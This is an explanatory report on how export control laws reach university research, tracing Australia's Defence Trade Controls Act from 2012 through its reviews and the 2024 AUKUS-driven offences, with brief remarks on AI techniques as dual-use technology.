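# Controlling dual-use AI research at universities: export control law, exemptions, inventories and licences

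## How export controls reach a university

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign recipients. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from hostile states and armed groups. The laws extend to dual-use items, which are made for civilian purposes but are also useful for weapons or military operations. They apply in universities because they cover knowledge, and university researchers develop and teach much of the science behind sensors, engines, encryption and disease.

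A researcher can therefore break an export control law without sending any object abroad. Emailing a design file can be enough, and in some countries so can a conversation with a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory. In 2009 a US court sentenced a retired university professor to four years in prison for arms export violations that involved a Chinese citizen. Bromley and Maletta (2018) cite the case as an example of how American authorities punish violations in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

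### From the control list to the laboratory

A control list is the official list of items that need permission. Australia's is the Defence and Strategic Goods List (DSGL), with military items in Part 1 and dual-use items in Part 2. An imaging sensor that a physics group builds for a telescope is a controlled item if it performs well enough to meet an entry in Part 2, whatever the group wants it for.

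The list also covers technology, which the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Guidance and Examples* (2024) defines as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and working knowledge. International wording narrows the definition to the portion of the information that lets a listed item reach its controlled level of performance. In this sense, the fabrication steps that make the group's sensor unusually sensitive are technology, unlike the optics its students learned in their second year.

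Training belongs in the definition because people often cannot learn a skill from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of it, but they still needed four years to detonate their own. Bromley and Maletta conclude from this and similar cases that technical data has had a limited effect on the spread of weapons where nobody also passed on the practical know-how. Their university example is Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's biological weapons programme around 1990. They think Taha probably acquired relevant knowledge during earlier doctoral study at the University of East Anglia in England. The case is weaker than it looks, though, because Taha researched diseases of crops such as wheat and tobacco, and it is unclear whether Iraq had sent Taha abroad to gain knowledge for weapons.

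An intangible transfer is the supply of technology without any shipment, for example by email, shared access or conversation. A lecturer makes one by giving a colleague overseas the password to a folder of controlled sensor designs, or by flying out and explaining the designs at a workshop. In *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*, written for Australia's defence minister, Thom (2018) noted that before 2016 a person needed a permit to take controlled technology out of the country on a USB stick, while electronic transfer of the same technology was unregulated.

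US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a US Commerce Department rule, applies this to technology and source code, the form of a program that people can read, but not to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. According to Stanford University's *Deemed Export* (2021), a release can happen when a foreign person reads the plans, hears someone explain them, or practises the technique under the guidance of somebody who knows it. So a professor in California who teaches a doctoral student on a foreign visa to run the sensor's fabrication process may have exported that process to the student's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

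Countries have differed on whether to control such releases. Australia made them an offence only in 2024. Bromley and Maletta wrote in 2018 that the European Union's dual-use regulation required no licence when a foreign student came to Europe and learned something sensitive on a course, though member states could add their own rules.

A permit is the government's permission for a controlled transfer; Americans call it a licence. In Australia, permits are granted by Defence Export Controls (DEC), a branch of the Department of Defence, which may grant one only if it is satisfied that the transfer would not prejudice the country's security, defence or international relations. The Australian Department of Defence's *Export Control Changes* (2024) gives the example of an Australian who wants to present controlled technology at an invitation-only conference in Australia. Unless the research is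 exempt or another exception applies, the speaker needs a permit for every attendee from a country that is not on a list of favoured countries.

Governments can also stop the transfer of an unlisted item because of its likely use or user, a power lawyers call a catch-all control. For example, the Australian defence minister could forbid a university to ship an ordinary laboratory pump to an institute that was helping to build nuclear weapons, even though the pump appeared on no list. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the minister can block unlisted items bound for a foreign military only if they are physical goods, and can block services only if they may assist a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Neither rule seems to cover an unlisted algorithm that a researcher emails to a foreign army for use in conventional weapons, though separate sanctions laws may apply. In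 2018, Thom identified inadequate control of emerging technology as a weakness of the Australian system.

AI research mostly comes under these laws through its connection to a listed product. Code that steers a listed drone is probably information specific to a listed item, but a general method for training neural networks hardly is. In late 2024, the Australian Department of Defence gave algorithms as an example of technical data. A control list can also name a technology without tying it to a product, so the form of these laws doesn't prevent a government from listing an AI technique itself.

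### The four regimes behind the lists

National lists are similar because most of their entries come from four multilateral export control regimes. Governments in these regimes agree on what to control, and each then writes the result into its own law. The founding years and aims in this table come from the Australian Department of Defence.

| Regime | Founded | What it tries to prevent | University work it can touch |
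|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | The spread of nuclear weapons through nuclear trade | Reactor and enrichment engineering |
| Australia Group | 1985 | The spread of chemical and biological weapons | Microbiology, chemical engineering |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | The spread of missiles, rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver weapons of mass destruction | Aerospace engineering |
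| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1995 | Destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and dual-use technology | Lasers, sensors, encryption, computer security |

Australia's list adds its own entries for firearms and explosives to those it takes from the regimes. The Australian Government (2024) said that its reviews of the list reflect the country's wider national interests as well as the regimes' decisions.

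The Wassenaar Arrangement is the most relevant of the four regimes to AI, since its lists cover electronics and software in general. It replaced COCOM, a committee through which Western states had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc since 1950. COCOM's members quarrelled over technology controls more than almost anything else, and European firms complained about the cost of the controls and doubted their effect on the Soviet Union. In the early 1990s the members limited the controls to information "required" for a listed item, and all four regimes later built on this structure.

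The wording of a control list entry can apply to researchers its drafters did not intend to cover. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on technology and software for breaking into computers and phones. Security researchers objected that the text also covered the tools and procedures they use to test systems and report flaws. In 2017, after the United States pressed for a revision, the members added notes that exempted vulnerability disclosure from the controls.

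New entries have since become harder to agree on. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and its 42 members include Russia, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), an article in the electronics trade press, Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since 2022, and several European states have responded with national controls on emerging technologies. Wassenaar members did revise existing entries in 2025, including those on lasers and cameras. Australia Group participants have discussed the benefits and risks of AI at a meeting on chemical and biological controls. For now, though, a new dual-use control on an AI technique is more likely to come from individual governments than from Wassenaar.

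### Why the regimes turned to email and conversation

The regimes had listed technology from the start, but many national laws still treated an export as a physical object crossing a border. In 2000, according to Bromley and Maletta, even large international companies found it hard to communicate electronically across borders. By 2003, licensing officials were seeing a marked rise in the volume of controlled software and data that companies sent electronically.

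Wassenaar's members responded in stages. In 2001 they agreed that national law should allow controls on listed software and technology regardless of how they are transferred. Thom dates the next agreements, on arms brokering and electronic transfer, together to 2003 and 2006, but the plenary statements in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) date them separately. In 2003 the members addressed brokers, who arrange arms deals between other parties, and unlisted items bound for countries under arms embargoes, with an emphasis on terrorism. At the 2005 plenary they considered growing international concern about unregulated supply "by oral or electronic means", and in 2006 they adopted a document of best practices on intangible transfers.

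Between those meetings, in 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to control materials and technology for weapons of mass destruction. The Council was alarmed by the network through which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology. Germany also hosted a meeting in Berlin that year on intangible transfers for members of all the regimes. The Missile Technology Control Regime then began to prepare guidelines from a German proposal, and the Wassenaar Arrangement did the same from an American one, according to EU Monitor's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means*.

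The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommends that governments define in law what counts as an intangible export and when it occurs, and leave public information and basic scientific research uncontrolled. It also recommends that governments identify academic institutions that hold controlled technology, encourage them to appoint export control officers, require licence holders to record what they transferred and to whom, and carry out regular checks. Much of this depends on the universities' own diligence, because a conversation produces no customs declaration. Intangible transfers remain a concern, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices* include a paper on them that its members endorsed in July 2025.

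### Military advantage and open science

Governments that apply these laws to universities have two competing aims. They want to keep a military advantage, or at least avoid handing one to an adversary, which means limiting who learns certain things. They also want productive science, which depends on publication, foreign colleagues and students from many countries. *Understanding Export Controls*, a Cold War text published in The Scientist from a project on security controls and university research, described the American arrangement of the time, which exempted most academic research, as "a balance among the conflicting purposes of government".

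Australia's permit criteria reflect the conflict between security and open research. Officials must weigh the risk that a transfer will strengthen a potential adversary, and must also consider whether a refusal would harm Australian research. But harm to research counts under that criterion only to the extent that it may damage the country's security, defence or international relations. The criterion therefore gives little weight to openness for its own sake.

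With AI, governments fear capability diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to more actors. It can happen through published papers, released models, people who change employers or countries, theft, and independent work that arrives at the same result. Released models spread capabilities because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. Bromley and Maletta name similar channels for older technologies, including journal articles, university courses and the foreign purchase of companies.

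Australia has both widened and narrowed its export controls on research in little more than a decade. Its Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 extended the controls to intangible supply and publication. Researchers protested, and Parliament delayed the offences and then narrowed them in 2015. In 2024 it widened them again to cover supply to foreign people inside the country, but it also broadened the exemption for research meant for publication.

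The arguments are also unusually easy to trace because the Act provides for independent reviews. Thom drew on some 75 written submissions and 12 roundtables for the 2018 review. Peter Tesch and Graeme Samuel released another in December 2023, a few months before Parliament passed the latest amendments. The law affects ordinary academic life. Western Sydney University's *Defence Export Controls* warns researchers that they may need a permit to share listed technology with a foreign person in Australia, and that breaking the law is a criminal offence.

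## What Australia's 2012 law did to universities, and how it was narrowed

Before April 2016, an Australian laboratory needed a permit to ship a controlled virus overseas, but it could email instructions for producing or enhancing that virus without one. *Amendments to the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 to reduce regulatory burden*, a 2015 Department of Defence impact statement, gives this example. The catch-all control on services for weapons of mass destruction could in principle have covered such an email, but nobody had to tell the government about it.

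The department had drafted legislation to close the gap in 2006, according to the Department of Defence's *Regulation Impact Statement Defence Trade Controls Bill 2011* (2011). By 2011 it also had to consider a treaty that Australia and the United States had signed in 2007. The treaty would let approved organisations trade defence goods without a licence for each transaction, and as part of the agreement Australia had promised to control intangible supply and brokering.

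### A bill written for defence companies

The government introduced the Defence Trade Controls Bill on 2 November 2011, and the House of Representatives passed it within three weeks. According to the Office of Best Practice Regulation's *Strengthening Australia's Defence Export Controls*, the bill added controls on the intangible transfer of listed technology, on services related to listed items and on the brokering of supplies between places outside Australia. The government's 2012 amendments added an offence of publishing listed technology to the public, according to the Australian Government's memorandum on them, *Defence Trade Controls Bill 2011*. The department reasoned that nobody can effectively control a technology once it is in the public domain.

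The 2011 impact statement had a section on academic institutions, but its summary referred to costs to "some Australian defence businesses" and described these as potentially small for firms with sound processes. The Office of Best Practice Regulation, which checks such statements for the government, rated the statement adequate. The Senate Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Legislation Committee was more critical, finding that the department's consultation had been "seriously deficient" and had left officials unaware of likely side effects. Serious consultation with researchers began only in March 2012, four months after the bill reached Parliament.

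According to Mondaq's *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*, an article on a legal news site, the research sector wanted an up-front exception for information supplied in the course of fundamental research, both basic and applied. The department wanted to let people inside Australia, including foreign nationals, exchange information freely and to control everything that left the country. It relied on immigration checks to decide who came in. The Act followed the department's model, so a doctoral student from abroad could learn a controlled fabrication process in a Melbourne lab without any paperwork, while the supervisor needed a permit to email the same process to a co-author in Germany.

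Universities also thought the bill was stricter on research than its American counterpart, and objected to criminal penalties for publishing. By August 2012 the department and Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities, had both told the committee that their talks had failed. The committee then recommended that the Senate defer the bill. Mondaq's *Australian defence trade controls may affect pharmaceutical sector* notes that the committee also thought the bill might unintentionally harm biotechnology and nanotechnology.

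Stephen Smith, the defence minister, responded by appointing the industry figure Ken Peacock and the Chief Defence Scientist, Alex Zelinsky, to hold further talks. They proposed passing the law but postponing its penalties. Parliament passed it in November 2012, with a 24-month transition and a steering group to examine the law in the meantime. The transition started only when the treaty took effect on 16 May 2013, so the offences would begin in May 2015.

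### Testing the law before enforcing it

The Act required the Strengthened Export Controls Steering Group to assess the costs and risks of regulating intangible transfers, run a pilot programme and recommend amendments. The group also had to advise whether the Australian rules restricted university activities more than the American ones did, which was one of the universities' main complaints. Ian Chubb, Australia's Chief Scientist, chaired the group. According to the Senate committee, its members included the heads of the two main public research funders, university representatives, Zelinsky, and managers from BAE Systems, Boeing and Raytheon.

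Eight organisations from research and industry took part in the pilots. From May to September 2013 they applied the Act as written to examples from their own work and reported what went wrong. From September the group tested remedies on them, such as longer licences for low-risk work and the removal of controls on speech. Chubb also invited every Australian university to submit case studies.

The steering group checked 278 Australian publications on the topics most likely to involve controlled technology, and found it in nine, or about 3 per cent. The rate across all Australian research was probably much lower. The department concluded from this that it could stop requiring approval for dual-use publications. Under the original rule, someone would have had to check all 278 papers against the control list to find the nine, and a researcher who guessed wrong faced prosecution. The low rate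 is little guide to how dangerous the nine were, and the impact statement does not describe them.

The University of Sydney complained that the department had made the group's university members sign confidentiality undertakings, so they could tell their colleagues little. The Australian Government denied this in its *Government Response* (2013), saying that the group itself had agreed to leave official comment to the minister and the chair, and that other members were free to talk to the people they represented. Awareness among researchers stayed low. In 2014 most submissions to the Senate committee were positive, but Macquarie University reported that several staff, including senior researchers, still felt ill-equipped to deal with the Act. CORE, an association for computing research, still objected to the offences, the categories of research and the limits on intangible transfers.

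The Senate committee nonetheless considered the steering group a model for future consultation. It was less satisfied with the Defence Export Control Office, DEC's predecessor, which handled the permits. Confidential correspondence from industry described at least one case in which the office was restricting civilian items that had been exported to low-risk destinations for years. The office later met with the industry to work through the problem. Officials can widen controls through classification even while a committee is working to narrow them in law.

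### What compliance would cost

In its 2015 impact statement, the department estimated the cost of the original Act and of an amended version. It assumed 75 universities and research organisations, 500 defence companies and 100 dual-use companies, and averaged the costs over ten years. For the amended Act, the appendix gives lower figures than the main text. The table shows both sets in Australian dollars.

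| | Original Act | Amended Act, main text | Amended Act, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per university or research body | $232,094 | $196,688 | $142,000 |
| Yearly cost, all 75 | $17.4 million | $14.8 million | $10.7 million |
| Yearly cost, all sectors | $87.0 million | $72.0 million | $51.6 million |

In its *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2015*, the Office of Best Practice Regulation accepted the official saving of $35.4 million a year. That saving relies on figures in the appendix, and the main text's figures would give about $15 million. For a single university, the amendments cut the cost by either 15 or 39 per cent.

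Neither set of cost estimates deserves much weight, because only two pilot organisations supplied cost data and the department itself called the costing speculative. Public consultation brought 37 submissions but no further figures. One university warned that a small institution might pay as much as a large one that does more research, which is plausible because each needs somebody who understands the control list. Staff make up most of the estimate, at $312,500 of a university's first-year cost under both versions of the Act. The amendments' estimated saving in that year came mostly from legal advice, which fell from $70,000 to $10,000. They saved more in later years, by cutting the assumed yearly staff cost from about $156,000 to $78,000.

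The department promised to collect data on actual costs when the law came up for review. Thom's discussion of compliance costs in 2018 relied instead on what stakeholders wrote and said.

### What Parliament took out in 2015

The department decided that leaving the Act unchanged would be too costly. It also decided against removing the new controls altogether, because it feared losing access to American technology and jeopardising the treaty. It settled on a narrower law, which Parliament passed in March 2015.

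The amendments removed most controls on publication. Researchers would need approval to publish only the military technology in Part 1 of the DSGL. They could publish the dual-use technology in Part 2 without approval, unless the minister personally issued a notice forbidding it. Parliament also exempted dual-use technology supplied in preparation for publication, so an author could send a manuscript to a foreign journal, or a draft to an overseas co-author, without a permit. One reason for the changes was the pilot's finding on publications. Another was that universities had complained of a disadvantage against their American and British counterparts, who already had some exclusions for dual-use work.

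The second large exemption covered speech, so telephone and video conversations about listed technology no longer needed a permit unless the supply was for a military use or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Telling a colleague the password to a controlled file still counted as supply. The department argued that policing conversation was impractical and that people seldom talk in enough detail to pass on controlled technology. The second argument is more convincing for a quick call than for months of coaching by video, which could pass on some of the practical know-how that Bromley and Maletta thought mattered more than documents. But requiring permits for telephone calls would have been nearly impossible to enforce, and the exception for military uses kept the most worrying cases subject to the law.

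The brokering controls were narrowed in a similar way. Brokers now needed a permit for military items, but for dual-use items only if the deal was for a military use or a weapons programme, or if the regulator intervened. Universities gained less from this than multinational companies, whose staff might otherwise have counted as brokers when they helped a foreign parent company. Outside the statute, the department promised to extend the maximum licence from two years to five years or the life of a project, and to offer a single licence for all the activities within one project.

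The public first saw a draft of the bill on 17 December 2014, and comments were due by 30 January, when much of the academic community was on leave. Consultation still delayed the start of the offences. The government had planned to start them six months after the new law, about ten research submissions requested twelve months, and the Senate committee recorded that the final bill allowed twelve. Several submissions also proposed a defence for researchers who broke the law unwittingly while following their institution's compliance programme. Others proposed exceptions for teaching or for unpublished proprietary research. The committee's list of key amendments includes none of these proposals.

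Universities Australia welcomed the change in its release *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill is a positive outcome for universities* (2015), crediting Chubb's group and saying the amended law struck "the right balance". The critic Kevin Korb argued in *Submission in Response to the Defence Trade Controls Amendments Bill 2015* that the bill would fix only some of the Act's errors and ease only some of its burden. A university still needed a permit to send listed dual-use technology abroad in writing unless the exchange was leading to a publication, a requirement that covers a good deal of ordinary collaboration.

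The last important amendment required an independent review two years after the supply offences began, and further reviews at least every five years. The offences began on 2 April 2016, more than three years after Parliament passed the Act.

### How the law worked in its first two years

In April 2018 the defence minister appointed Vivienne Thom, a former Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, to carry out the first review. Thom received 46 submissions, then 29 more in a second round, which she opened after the department's submission alarmed the universities.

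The response to the daily running of the Act was warm. University staff praised their direct contacts at DEC. The Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes wrote that the early fears of harm to research "appear to have not materialised", and largely credited the 2015 amendments. The Australian Research Council, a public funder, saw no unnecessary restriction on research. Catriona Jackson, the incoming chief executive of Universities Australia, said DEC had observed that most inquiries from universities concerned work that fell well short of needing a permit. Researchers were asking out of caution, and Jackson wanted clearer definitions so that they would not have to.

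Permits were getting slower, though. DEC's standard was up to 15 working days for a routine application and up to 35 for one that other agencies had to see. The department gave Thom these figures, which cover all applicants under the Act, including companies.

| Period | Applications finalised | Late, up to 40 working days | Over 40 working days | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2016 | 183 | 31 | 7 | 21% |
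| 2017 | 218 | 31 | 24 | 25% |
| January 2018 to part of the third quarter | 169 | 44 | 11 | 33% |

The last column adds the two groups of late cases. The slower group was larger in early 2017, so it must be a separate count and not a subset of the other. The share of late applications rose steadily, but the longest delays were most common in 2017 and then became less common. These numbers understate how much delays matter to researchers, because even a two-week wait can badly disrupt a twelve-week project. Thom recommended that the department review its processing and resources.

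The new Act drew only about 200 applications a year, compared with the 2,960 applications for physical exports that the export control office assessed in 2012. The amendments may have confined the Act to a few risky transfers, or many people who needed a permit may not have known it. Thom heard a good deal of evidence for the second explanation. Researchers who did not think of their work as "defence" ignored the Act, and university administrators struggled to persuade them otherwise. One group had developed a fuel from algae that turned out to be good enough for jet engines, which might make it dual-use. Companies told Thom that smaller firms had no incentive to learn the rules because nobody saw any consequences for breaking them.

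The department's online search tool could lead a careful researcher to conclude that a controlled instrument was not on the control list. A search for "reflectometer", an instrument that measures reflections, found nothing, while a search for "reflectometers" found four controlled items.

### The same file by different routes

Submissions to Thom also described transfers that had the same result but were treated differently by the law. For example, an engineer in Brisbane would need a permit to email a controlled design to a partner in Singapore, or to carry it there on a USB stick. Northrop Grumman Australia pointed out that the engineer would need no permit to save the file in an email account at home, fly to Singapore, open it there and hand it over. Queensland University of Technology described a similar route through a virtual private network, which lets a traveller reach the university's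 files from abroad. Murdoch University added that a set of slides might need a permit even if a similar research talk did not.

These differences arose because the supply offence applied only when, at the moment of transfer, the supplier was in Australia and the recipient was abroad. The talk and the slides were treated differently because speech was exempt.

Thom thought it impossible to say with certainty whether people were exploiting these loopholes, and recommended that the rules stop depending on the technical method of transfer. A consistent rule would be easier for universities to explain, but the simplest way to achieve it is to control every route, which would subject them to more controls.

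### The dispute over unlisted technology

The department asked Thom for much more than consistency. It wanted the power to require a permit for supplying any technology, listed or unlisted, to a foreign entity once the government had notified the supplier that the technology was significant to national defence or could be used against Australia's interests. It wanted the minister to be able to prohibit the supply of unlisted technology outright. It also wanted to extend the controls on publication, supply before publication and brokering to sensitive categories of dual-use technology, which would have reversed part of the 2015 settlement.

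The department first argued that the control list lags behind research because the export control regimes are slow to agree on new entries. One of its examples was hypersonic flight, at around five times the speed of sound or more. Data from this research can help shorten civilian flights or design missiles, but it often escaped control because it counted as basic scientific research or fell below the list's technical threshold. Another example was research on 3D printing with inert fillers, which ultimately aimed to print rocket and artillery propellants. No regime had yet listed the printing methods.

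The department also argued that Australia's own access to technology was at stake. About 60 per cent of its equipment spending went to American products, and the United States could withhold technology from countries it did not trust to protect it. Michael Shoebridge, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who wrote in a personal capacity, extended the argument to early research. Australia and the United States would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to secure the Joint Strike Fighter, a stealth aircraft that grew out of some 30 years of research, and he thought the early research behind the next such weapon deserved equal protection. He named artificial intelligence and autonomy as areas the rules did not yet regulate. But he recognised that self-driving technology can be used in cars as well as tanks, and proposed that regulators work with researchers to judge the risks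 and focus on which country would use the research.

The department gave Thom classified evidence in an annex, and briefings from other agencies tended to support it. Thom reported that the case studies showed that the law failed, in certain circumstances, to keep technology from foreign people in Australia whom the government had identified as hostile. That is reasonably good evidence for a gap in the rules on location, since Thom was used to judging intelligence material and had no obvious stake in the outcome. The public case for a power over unlisted technology was weaker. The department's published examples show why certain research might be valuable to a foreign military, but none describes a transfer that did any damage.

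Universities Australia read the proposal as a power to stop the export of any technology "at any time, at its sole discretion". It mainly argued that this uncertainty would make research worth less from the start, because a company that funds research wants to know whether it will be able to sell the result. The control list may be slow and hard to read, but it is public and Parliament can disallow changes to it. The Australian Academy of Science feared that the department could suppress the publication of any research. Go8 (2019), an association of eight research-intensive universities, said it was "dismayed and concerned". It had asked Thom which foreign entities the department had in mind, since the term might cover foreign-born Australian researchers, doctoral students and visiting fellows. Others worried that universities would have to keep registers of their researchers' nationalities,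 which might conflict with anti-discrimination law.

Alan Finkel, who had succeeded Chubb as Chief Scientist, noted that Australia is a net beneficiary of technology sharing, and he doubted that the risk of leakage justified stricter rules, given how hard compliance is to monitor. The department also started from Australia's dependence on foreign technology, but it concluded that Australia must reassure the United States by controlling more, whereas Finkel thought Australia had more to lose if sharing declined. Which of them is right depends on what Australia's partners would do. The American military might well want tighter rules, while a foreign university choosing a collaborator would prefer fewer permits. A country that gains from sharing overall can still suffer badly from one transfer, so Finkel's point is a good argument against a broad power but a weaker one against stopping a particular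 transfer to a particular army.

Thom accepted that the gaps were real but rejected the department's way of closing them. The review recommended that the department work with universities and industry on a proposal to address all three problems: the limits on location, the lack of control over dangerous unlisted technology, and the weak control of emerging and sensitive items. It said any new power should depend on the technology, the end user and the end use, and decisions should be open to scrutiny. Thom suggested that experts from inside and outside the department could identify the technologies, and that the minister could make the decisions personally.

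Thom also explained why adding more items to the DSGL would not be enough. International agreement takes time, and a listing triggers every law that refers to the list, including the customs rules. Relying on the list, as the universities preferred, would therefore make controls slower to introduce. Thom was willing to consider extending the minister's power to prohibit the supply of unlisted technology if somebody found a satisfactory way to specify the technology it covered. This left the hardest question open, since the department had asked for the power because it could not say in advance what it would need to control.

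The government published the review in February 2019 and accepted a working group with universities and others. Press coverage on both sides treated the result as a defeat for the department, as in iTnews' *Defence's bid for new technology restrictions scuttled by Thom review*. Universities Australia's *Common Sense Prevails* (2019) called the review "a victory for common sense". That was a generous reading, because Thom had endorsed the department's account of all three gaps. Universities still considered the Act generally fit for purpose, according to Universities Australia's *Submission to the 2023 Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2023). But the next reviewers, Tesch and Samuel, reported broad agreement among those they consulted that "business as usual" would no longer do.

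### How good the evidence is

The best-supported lesson of these years is that testing the law before enforcing it helped. The pilots turned a general dispute about academic freedom into specific problems, such as how the law treated telephone calls and manuscripts, which Parliament could then fix. Universities that had fought the bill in 2012 were praising the regulator by 2018. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much harm the original version would have done, but those who had predicted harm later said they had not seen it. They had little reason to flatter the department, particularly while it was asking for more power over them.

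The universities' testimony is much weaker evidence about security. Universities can say whether permits delay their projects, but they are poorly placed to know whether a foreign army obtained something useful. An organisation may also like a rule because it requires little of the organisation. Thom's review drew on submissions, roundtables, meetings and classified briefings, and its public version contains no estimate of how many harmful transfers the Act had prevented or missed. The minister issued no prohibition notices under the Act in the 2017–18 financial year, which could mean that there were no harmful transfers to stop or that they went unnoticed.

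The permit figures have the same weakness, because they count only the people who applied. Estimating how many should have applied would require checking a sample of emails, shared folders or research projects against the control list, much as the steering group had done with the 278 publications.

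## How the 2024 amendments reached people inside Australia

After Thom's review in 2018, a person in Australia could still give controlled technology to a foreign national who was also in Australia without a permit. The government knew about this gap but did not act until 2024, when it also needed stricter controls to secure a trade exemption from the United States.

In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS, a partnership to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other military technology together, including AI. Export licences slowed this work, and in July 2023 the three countries' leaders agreed to remove most licence requirements between them. But Walker-Munro (2024) notes in *A missed opportunity* that American law required the partners to have export controls comparable to those of the United States. The United States controlled deemed exports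 and the re-export of American items from one foreign country to another, while Australia's permit rules covered neither.

According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Deep Dives* (2024), a briefing for universities, the exemption would replace about 900 permits that Australian law had required for exports to the United States and Britain, worth A$5 billion a year. It would also remove the licence requirement for 70 per cent of the defence exports to Australia that came under American rules on military items. Most of the benefit goes to companies that ship equipment. A university with no American defence contracts gains much less, but the new offences still apply to it.

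### What the 2023 review added

In August 2023 the government appointed Peter Tesch, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Defence, and Graeme Samuel, president of the National Competition Council, to carry out the second review of the Act. They received 61 submissions, held six round tables and delivered ten recommendations on 15 December. By then the government had already drafted its own amending bill, which the reviewers thought closely matched their recommendations. Their report is therefore more useful for seeing where they wanted to go beyond the bill than for tracing its origins.

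Tesch and Samuel thought the Act had so far struck a reasonable balance, and noted an "apparent lack of serious, deliberate breaches". They wanted stricter rules because they expected the risk to grow. They expected closer work with AUKUS partners to bring more valuable technology into Australia, and thought a government could exploit the need for consensus to disrupt the export control regimes for political reasons.

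Tesch and Samuel's first recommendation was a general provision for unlisted technology, the power that Thom had declined to endorse without a better way to specify what it covered. They explained that a supply would need scrutiny if the customer or end user was a foreign military, or somebody linked to one, and the item could strengthen another country's forces or otherwise harm the national interest. The recommendation itself does not require a military customer and covers any unlisted supply that "may prejudice Australia's national interest". The reviewers took the national interest to include human rights and reputation.

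These rules would affect universities very differently. The narrower one would close a real gap by requiring a laboratory to get permission before emailing an unlisted drone-steering algorithm to a foreign army's research institute. Under the broader one, the laboratory might also need permission to share face-recognition research with a foreign police force, or with a company that could embarrass Australia. To address the old complaint about uncertainty, the reviewers proposed that the department and the universities write detailed criteria together, with case studies to show how they apply. That would help only if the criteria were written before the power was created.

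The reviewers also wanted heavier penalties. They thought the existing fines were a minor cost of business for large firms and pointed to competition law, where a company can face a fine of A$50 million, three times its gain or 30 per cent of its turnover, whichever is greatest. The National Tertiary Education Union, which represents university staff, worried about researchers who break the law without knowing it. Six of Australia's 44 universities account for more than half of the sector's research spending, and the six that spend least account for 1.5 per cent, so staff at small institutions often lack trained support. The reviewers replied that better guidance, proportionate penalties and the courts would keep this risk small. I think the union's concern still stands, because guidance is of little use to a university that has nobody to apply it.

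Most of the other recommendations concerned administration: accredited advisers in universities, stronger investigative powers, simpler permits, a forum of senior officials for hard cases, and a definition of exempt research closer to the American one. The reviewers also thought the brokering rules wasted the regulator's time, since a harmful transfer does the same damage whether or not an agent arranges it.

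The defence minister, Richard Marles, tabled the report and the government's response on 20 March 2024. According to the Parliament of Australia, a Senate committee held its public hearing on the bill on 1 March, so witnesses testified before the report was public. The Australian Department of Defence's *Government's response to the review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2024) lists seven recommendations as agreed and the other three as agreed in principle. Defence Connect's trade press report, *Government reveals response, recommendations to Defence Controls Act review*, gives five of each and puts the provision for unlisted technology among those agreed only in principle. Parliament did not enact that provision in 2024. Every new offence depends on the control list, and the fines do not rise with turnover.

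### The three new offences

Parliament passed the amendments on 27 March 2024, and they came into force on 1 September. Criminal penalties for the new offences applied from 1 March 2025, after a six-month transition. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units (A$825,000 at the November 2024 rate), or both.

| Section | What needs a permit | Military items (Part 1) | Dual-use items (Part 2) |
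|---|---|---|---|
| 10A | Supplying listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia | All | All |
| 10B | Passing on, outside Australia, listed goods or technology that came from Australia | All except firearms | Only the Sensitive and Very Sensitive lists |
| 10C | Helping or training a foreign person abroad, if the helper is Australian and also abroad | All | None |

Section 10A matters most to universities. The Act defines a foreign person as anyone who is not an Australian citizen, permanent resident, company or public authority. A Chinese physicist with Australian permanent residence is therefore not a foreign person, while a British colleague on a temporary visa is one and needs an exemption. Supply includes giving access, so adding a student to a shared folder counts. This applies even if the university employs the student, because the Act treats a university's supply to its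 own employee as a supply to another person. The section covers technology and software but not equipment, so a foreign student may operate a controlled sensor as long as nobody passes on the listed technology behind it.

Section 10B covers Australian items after they leave the country. It applies where the original export needed a permit, whether or not the exporter obtained one. For example, a university might lawfully send a partner in Singapore a design from the Very Sensitive list, the part of the dual-use list with the tightest rules. If the partner gives the design to a Malaysian firm a month later without an Australian permit, the partner commits an offence under Australian law. The university isn't liable, but the department expects it to warn the partner and may take a breach into account in later applications. Prosecuting somebody in Singapore who never visits Australia would be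 difficult, so the warning may do more to prevent breaches than the penalty does.

The offence also stops applying 12 months after the original export of a military or Very Sensitive item, or six months after that of a Sensitive one. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) justifies this time limit by the burden of having to keep asking for permission. The limit reduces paperwork but makes less sense for knowledge, since a design for a missile part is about as useful to a foreign army after a year as before. For dual-use items, section 10B also does not apply if the onward supply starts or ends in one of 31 favoured countries. A German partner could therefore pass a sensitive Australian design to a Chinese company without an Australian permit, though German and European rules would still apply.

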